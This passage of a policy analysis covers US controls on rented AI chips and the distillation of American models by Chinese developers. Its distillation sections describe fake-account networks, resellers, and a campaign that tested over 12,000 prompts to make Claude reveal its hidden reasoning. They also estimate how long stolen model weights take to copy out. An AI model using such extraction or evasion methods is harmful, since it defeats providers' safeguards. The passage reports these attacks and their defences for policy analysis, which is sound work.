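Employees of the companies involved know much more. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill of 2025, would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. A $50 million fine would earn a whistleblower $5 million to $15 million, which could compete with what a smuggler pays for silence. Rewards seem a good use of a small enforcement budget, because BIS would pay them only from fines it had collected. But it may be unable to collect a fine from a shell company abroad that has no assets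 left.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A chip could also help prove its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fibre. A cautious checker would allow 1,500 km, because radio links and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

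A chip's reply can't arrive faster than the signal can travel, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because slow equipment and indirect cable routes also add delay. The test is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has been moved.

How well reply times can show that a chip is outside China depends on geography. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is enough to rule out China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. By the same cautious rule, a server there would need a reply in less than 1 millisecond, which leaves very little time for the equipment at either end to process the signal.

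The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied it out of the chip, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that is kept offline doesn't respond at all. BIS would have to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate, even though some honest customers keep their systems offline for security.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that its sponsors want to pass with the annual defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the government 180 days to require them on controlled chips and made exporters tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

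Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected in August 2025 that building hidden access or a remote off-switch into chips would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This is a strong objection to an off-switch, but a location check only requires the chip to send a signed reply to a timing request, which doesn't let anyone disable the chip or read its data. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had built optional software that can help locate its chips. Location checks are therefore evidently feasible, though voluntary ones mainly monitor customers who weren't going to smuggle chips.

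Nvidia has a better commercial argument. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. A legal requirement for location checks would give those regulators, and other foreign customers, a real feature to cite.

### Why rental was outside the rules

None of these tools would have caught a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. Export law traditionally covered goods, software and technical information that left one country for another. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The customer received the results of a calculation, which BIS did not count as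 an export of the computer.

The October 2023 rule covered chips supplied "to or for" Chinese companies and stopped them from ordering through their offices abroad (Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023)). BIS did not mention the case of a Malaysian company buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese one. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, with data centres built partly to serve customers in China.

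### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to address both smuggling and rental with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries had a quota, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

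Small orders were exempt. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

A quota limits smuggling and rental without requiring anyone to detect them, because a country can't pass on chips that it never received. But it also limits honest customers in that country. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, called the US quotas "poorly calibrated" and objected to "a country-by-country quota system" for mainstream products, whatever their use. Governments in the middle tier also had clear reason to object, because the US was limiting their chip supply over what customers in neighbouring countries might do.

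Companies were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). Industry and allied governments had protested the original rule.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the replacement took 18 months. After a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule remained legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In place of the rule, companies had guidance from May 2025. According to Kharon, it said that cloud services for training a Chinese company's models might need a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence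 or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial rental didn't meet that description.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule drops the worldwide quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule and instead regulates the data centres' customers.

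The main clause requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips these companies can use. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed the limit.

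BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", so splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A network connection between sites is enough for them to count as linked.

The ownership test applies to the customer's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres also have to check whether people or companies in China own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the controls "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may also be needed when a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train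 models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. On a literal reading, this could cover a European developer that rents a large cluster and sells access to its model to a business in Shanghai.

A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The supplier must get evidence of the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. This gives both of them a reason to keep records, and the supplier can no longer defend itself by saying it didn't ask.

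The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the new use, as The National Law Review explains, even though the chips have not moved. Suppliers who ship without a licence have to warn buyers about this. The controls also still apply if a company builds the chips into a foreign-made server, even when the chips are only a small part of its value. Many other American components are exempt in that case.

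A separate clause requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but suppliers must report these shipments monthly, listing the product, quantity, TPP, parties and destination of each. The exemption doesn't cover rentals, so Oracle could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence under this clause but would still need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Tencent.

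The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries (Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. According to The Legal 500, most shipments there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, and some approved recipients need no licence.

Rentals used only for "commercial recommender systems" are exempt once the company files a report with BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content based on users' behaviour, such as the next video in a social media feed. According to Legal 500, the exemption excludes systems that contain generative models. It spares companies like ByteDance some disruption to their ordinary business, but the same chips can also train language models, and BIS would have to rely on the filing to know how the company is using them.

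Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting at the deadline, or to one whose application fails. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

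BIS will also decide data-centre applications case by case, but it has not published the factors it will weigh, so the rule is hard to assess in advance. It could be mainly a register of Chinese rentals if BIS approves most applications, or close to a ban on large rentals if BIS refuses most of them.

### The claim that rental was already illegal

BIS also claimed in the rule's introduction that the October 2023 control on chips supplied "for" a Chinese company had always covered data centres where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. This claim could matter as much as the new limit. BIS advised companies that had broken the October 2023 requirement to report themselves.

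Taken with the new limit, this gives two tests, and a data centre can fail either one:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | TPP rented | 12 million TPP limit | Over-50% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 to one company | 9.5 million | Under | Over |
| 10,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | Over | Under |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | Under | Under |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems right. BIS had published an opinion that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and it said nothing to the contrary while an industry grew up around the practice. The new interpretation is also awkward for the rule's supporters. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar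 praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". If those rentals had been illegal since 2023, the loophole would have been much smaller.

BIS may have good reasons to make the claim anyway. It gives operators that served Chinese companies a reason to confess and cooperate, and gives BIS leverage over data centres that depend on future shipments. A court might still reject the claim if BIS tried to punish someone.

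### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit is low for training a frontier model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and at 40% utilisation it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. So 750 of them, running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, perform

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A rental just under the limit supplies about a tenth of that in three months. At that rate, it would take over two years to match GPT-4's training compute and more than 12 years to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

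But 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 750 H100s could repeat that training in about five months. V3 was close to the best models of its time, though it is well behind those of 2026. A company could also use the chips for small experiments, or to adapt an existing open-weight model, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

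The limit also leaves plenty of room for inference. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Even at 10% utilisation, 750 H100s could generate over 900,000 tokens a second with such a model, enough to serve roughly 90,000 people at once if each received ten tokens a second.

A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. BIS counts what each data centre or linked group provides, so ten separate rentals of 700 H100s could each stay under the limit. The company would struggle to use those 7,000 chips for a single training run across separate sites, and if it connected the sites, they would probably count as linked. It could still use the chips for inference, because each site can serve its own users without being connected to the others. The limit therefore does much more to prevent large training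 runs than to restrict the total computing power that Chinese companies rent.

The rule leaves a larger gap inside the United States. It covers exports and later transfers abroad, and chips in an American data centre have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not cover a Chinese company that rents them. American authorities can at least inspect the data centre and question its staff. But if the purpose is to deny Chinese developers computing power, renting chips in Virginia defeats it as much as renting them in Johor.

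Congress could close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to the remote use of controlled items. BIS could then require licenses for remote access even when nothing is shipped, and it would have a firmer legal basis than reinterpreting the word "for" would give it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

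### How a breach would come to light

Evidence of a breach of the rental limit is in customer contracts, user accounts and billing records, which belong to the operator. An inspection or location check would not reveal the breach, because every server would still be in its rack in Malaysia.

Electricity use is a poor way to detect rentals of this size. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the limit draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. The May 2025 guidance had directed suppliers' attention to data centres of over 10 megawatts. In a 100-megawatt facility, a rental at the limit would be about 1% of the load, and the electricity bill would not show who the customer was.

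Information about violations will most likely come from a supplier who asks for records and gets evasive answers, a former employee, or the Chinese company itself, if it publishes details of a model that needed more computing power than it could have had in China. Operators with a lot to lose will probably comply, because they need new chips every few years and BIS can stop the supply. Small operators set up for one Chinese customer have less to lose, and they can close once they have been paid. BIS can also threaten the countries that host them. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by imposing import restrictions or adding companies to the Entity List.

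### What companies and host countries object to

Companies object mainly to the record-keeping requirements. Suppliers must find out about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A data centre that rents to a reseller may not know who is using the chips, and the reseller may regard its client list as a trade secret. BIS made the rule binding without giving companies time to renegotiate, though it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster highlights the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for companies to comment on.

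The rule also burdens some friendly countries. Its clauses on chip manufacturing favour designers from a list of allied countries, and Holland & Knight notes that Israel is not on the list. Israeli designers of advanced chips therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

In the five newly controlled countries, the exemption for American buyers gives local companies reason to complain. A Malaysian operator must wait for a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia receives the same chips and files a monthly report. Malaysia has chosen to cooperate so far. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If Malaysia shared that information with BIS, American officials would have better evidence than their one officer for the region could collect. Malaysia has a reason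 to share it, because BIS considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licences.

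## Limiting the copying of American models by distillation

A developer that is short of chips can save some of the work by training its model on a stronger model's answers. Hardware controls don't prevent this, because the developer only needs an internet connection and an account that seems to belong to someone else. American AI companies have therefore done most of the policing. The White House took up their complaint in April 2026, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers the accusation.

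### From matching probabilities to copying text

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model being trained the "student". The standard method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google. They wanted to compress large models into small ones that cost less to run, and they had full access to both.

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

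pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 69%, 21% and 10%. The student calculates its own probabilities, q, at the same temperature, and training reduces the loss

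L = α T² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + (1 − α)(−log q′)

The sum is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they diverge. The last term is the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, and q′ is the student's probability for that token at a temperature of 1. The developer chooses α to balance the two terms, and the factor T² keeps the first term from losing influence at high temperatures.

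The student model also learns from the probabilities the teacher model gives to wrong answers. For a question about Australia's capital, they show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, which a list of correct answers would not show. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the student gets 100,000 numbers to match at every position in the text.

Companies that sell access to their models return text and, at most, a few of these probabilities. In the example, a customer would just receive "Canberra". But the customer can collect many questions and answers, and train a student to predict each answer token by token:

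L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, except that the teacher model wrote the examples.

The customer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, and a score takes far fewer tokens than a full answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

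### What a student learns, and why companies hide reasoning

DeepSeek ran one of the best public tests of distillation, using its own model as the teacher. In January 2025 it reported fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its new R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it without a teacher, by rewarding correct answers.

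Distillation did much worse in an older test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the new models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style. They had hardly improved on factual knowledge or on tasks that the examples didn't cover well.

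The two results are compatible if distillation mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it learned in earlier training. Qwen had already been trained on plenty of mathematics, and R1's examples showed it how to work through a problem. The small models of 2023 lacked the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers. A developer therefore still needs a strong base model, and training one takes a lot of chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a similar distinction in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He says that blocking distillation first affects the later refinement of a model, while limits on rented chips affect the large initial training run.

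R1's examples included its reasoning, the steps that such models write out before they answer. A student model trained only on a problem's final answer, such as 204, learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. A solution of 5,000 tokens gives it a method, with a training target at every step. American companies therefore hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that a model writing software has to show its code and most of the commands it issues, because these run on the customer's machine. A Chinese developer can test which code works and train on that without seeing the reasoning. This is a serious gap, since a model would also need to write software to help build its successor.

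The safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or hacking are less likely to transfer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that a distilled student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even from examples that have little to do with either. That finding comes from the company's own research. If it's right, filters that block questions about viruses would not keep a student from becoming more useful to someone who makes them.

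### The price of a million answers

Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable, its best generally available model, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). If answers average 2,000 tokens, a million of them use 2 billion tokens and cost $100,000, not counting the questions. Customers usually pay for hidden reasoning too. If that raised the number of output tokens tenfold, the bill would be $1 million.

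Suppose the developer hired people instead, and each answer took an hour of skilled work at $50. A million answers would cost $50 million.

The developer could also have its own model attempt each problem repeatedly and keep the answers that pass an automatic check. If its own tokens cost $2 per million and one attempt in ten succeeds, a million correct answers take 20 billion tokens and cost $40,000, which is less than buying them would cost. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, they cost $4 million, and if the model never succeeds, this method produces nothing.

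So copying is most useful on problems at or beyond the limit of what the student model can do, and on work that no automatic test can check. A developer close behind the leader has less to gain from copying on ordinary tasks. These prices also apply only if the developer pays for access, and Anthropic says the networks that supply such access often use stolen credit cards and account keys.

### The accusations

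Nearly all the evidence against particular Chinese companies comes from their American competitors, because only they can see the traffic.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a February 2026 memo that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically. Mahmood, a witness before the same committee, quotes the memo as describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Lin reports that OpenAI has since linked part of another effort, aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, to people associated with Moonshot.

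Anthropic has published much more detail. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in its February accusation to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

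In June it made a larger claim about Alibaba. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, describes a letter to senators that alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September the company had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million and added others:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Average per day |
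|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts don't measure how much the companies learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed them its replies, so part of that traffic was simply a service to users. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for its Qwen experiment, so even 1% of Alibaba's alleged total would be a substantial training set.

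The American government has since endorsed the main claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai). The advisory concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. It also said that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this does not say Beijing directed them. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the records of who asked Claude what belong to Anthropic, so the advisory is probably not a fully independent check on the claims.

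Better outside evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found Chinese companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other American tools to write training data for Qwen and other systems, and software to automate the work. The review establishes that the practice is common in China, but it can't confirm Anthropic's counts or show how much the practice contributed to any leading Chinese model.

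Tests of the models themselves have given weaker evidence. In 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74% of a sample of R1's writing to OpenAI. But the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model can pick up the style from that text without anyone having distilled ChatGPT.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime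 of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

### Stolen weights and open models

Distillation gives the student model an imperfect copy of some of the original model's abilities. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, can run it at once, and can remove its safeguards. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of stealing weights, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* notes that Alibaba obtained neither Claude's weights nor its source code or training data. The law is also much clearer on stealing trade secrets than on distillation. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies.

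A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the company limits traffic out of the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, the copy takes more than 11 days, and staff have time to notice it. The limit is practical because those servers normally send out text, which takes up very little space. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

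Companies can also give fewer employees access to the weights, require two people to approve a transfer, and keep the files encrypted in storage. These measures slow down their researchers and may not be enough. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to hacking, and judged that no company could yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable governments. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft as well as limits on distillation. Theft threatens his plan more than distillation does, because a single theft could erase the lead in a day.

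Much distillation is lawful and ordinary. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that even these American agencies call the technique legitimate. They object to using false accounts, concealing where requests come from and evading providers' restrictions.

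### Why text is harder to police than chips

At about four bytes a token, the million answers in the example above would take up 8 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. All 151 million of Alibaba's alleged exchanges, at the same length, would fit on one hard drive. A server with eight H100s, by contrast, weighs about 130 kg and has serial numbers.

The bigger difficulty is that a company sells text to millions of people and wants to sell more. The same answer can fix a customer's program and train a rival's model, and the request need not show which use is intended. Buyers can also copy and resell the text, so a Chinese developer may not need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought its transcripts from intermediaries that had logged real users' conversations.

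Unlike a chip seller, which loses track of its product after delivery, a model company sees every request as it arrives and can change the terms of service for everyone overnight. The defences below all depend on this advantage.

### Checking identities and linking accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China or their foreign subsidiaries. These buyers get around the restriction through resellers, known in China as transfer stations, which open large numbers of accounts under false names. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can ask for proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Checking every customer would catch more of these accounts, but it would also put off honest customers and require Anthropic to store millions of identity documents. Even then, a reseller could pay real people to sign up.

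Counting requests per account doesn't detect distillation well either. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, which an automated programming tool could plausibly send. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six per account per day, which is fewer than many ordinary users send.

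So the company has to link the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing and repeated wording. Alibaba's requests were easier to connect because they carried the same fixed instruction. Moonshot's were questions from real customers and would have been harder to spot by their content. Closing accounts also works only briefly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

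The main drawback of measures against distillation is false alarms. The September advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would spoil the training data and leave the distiller unsure what had gone wrong. The Next Web objects that every customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A customer banned by mistake would at least know and could complain. Anthropic initially hid the anti-distillation safeguards in Fable 5 but made them visible after developers protested.

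Companies can warn each other about distillation, and Anthropic says it shares technical signs of it with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. They need to do this because a distiller can go to whichever good model is easiest to copy, so one company's defences partly just move the copying to another company's models. Zhipu, for example, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those had weaker protections. But sharing customer data with competitors raises privacy and antitrust concerns, and a mistaken warning could shut a business out of every leading model at once.

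### Withholding the reasoning, or the model

Chinese developers responded to the summaries by finding ways to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. One tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would work and built a larger campaign on the few that did. Anthropic now encrypts the reasoning and stops new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depends on.

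ChinaTalk reports the companies' own estimates of how well their safeguards work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says that testers it asked to extract hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. No outsider has checked either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

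Defences against distillation appear to have begun to hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) names them alongside the chip rules as a threat to Chinese releases, and Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November 2026, is late. The rule on rented chips came into force that same month, so it is unclear which of the two caused the delay.

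Because of this secrecy, honest customers can't see how a model reached a doubtful answer, and developers lose some freedom to edit conversations in their own software.

Keeping a model off the open market is the best protection against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the public. But a company that withheld every model from the public would give up most of its revenue, and its customers would lose the benefit of its work.

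### Courts and sanctions

The leading American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model. A breach of contract should be easy to argue, but the company first has to prove who was behind an account opened under a false name, and then collect damages from a defendant in China. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a compliance specialist says that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

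American developers have an even weaker claim under copyright. American law protects only works with a human author, and Anthropic's commercial terms give the customer whatever rights exist in Claude's answers. A copyright claim would also be awkward for Anthropic, because in June 2025 a federal judge accepted its defence that training on books it had bought was fair use, and a Chinese developer could make much the same argument about text it had paid for. Prosecutors would have a stronger case over stolen credit cards and false identities, at least against resellers within reach of American courts.

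The government can act without going to court by putting a company on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that this would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific.

Washington has hesitated to carry out the threat. In June, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list the year before, but that the administration had held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

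A listed company would lose easy access to American goods and software. Listing would not directly stop the copying, because Anthropic already refuses to serve these companies and the resellers that supply them already break its rules. The threat of listing might deter Alibaba, which has a large international business to lose, more than a start-up with few American suppliers.

### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

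American policymakers have also discussed restricting the models that Chinese developers give away. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the discussions began when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which came close to the leading American models in ability at a much lower price. Some public bodies are already banned from buying Chinese models. A source at a Chinese developer worries that Congress could go further and make it illegal to download or use them.

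Such a ban would be hard to enforce against individuals, because the files are already on computers around the world. Businesses would mostly obey it. They use the models for their low price, and small and medium-sized companies would lose the most. Nvidia has signed open letters against restrictions, and it has a financial interest in opposing them, since companies that run open models need chips.

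Barring Americans from using Chinese models would also do little about distillation. A Chinese developer can copy Claude whether or not Americans may use the result, and it earns nothing when someone downloads free weights. It would lose some paying American users and some of the customer conversations that Anthropic says Xiaomi and others fed into Claude to make training data. A ban makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws in the models, or as a way to keep copied abilities from undercutting the companies that paid to develop them. But American developers would gain from reduced competition even if a banned model had not been distilled from theirs, so a ban aimed at distillation should at least require evidence of distillation for each model it covers.

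## Measuring whether the restrictions hold China back

If the restrictions work, Chinese models should be further behind American ones than they would be otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions, so analysts measure the gaps in ability and compute, then estimate how much of the ability gap comes from the compute gap.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measures China's lag as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. It estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

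In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. If that gap corresponds to the average lag, one point represents about a month. But each score has a margin of error of about three to five points, so a change of a month or two in the lag could easily be noise.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a general comparison covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that the researchers were comparing hacking skill, so the result may not apply to other abilities.

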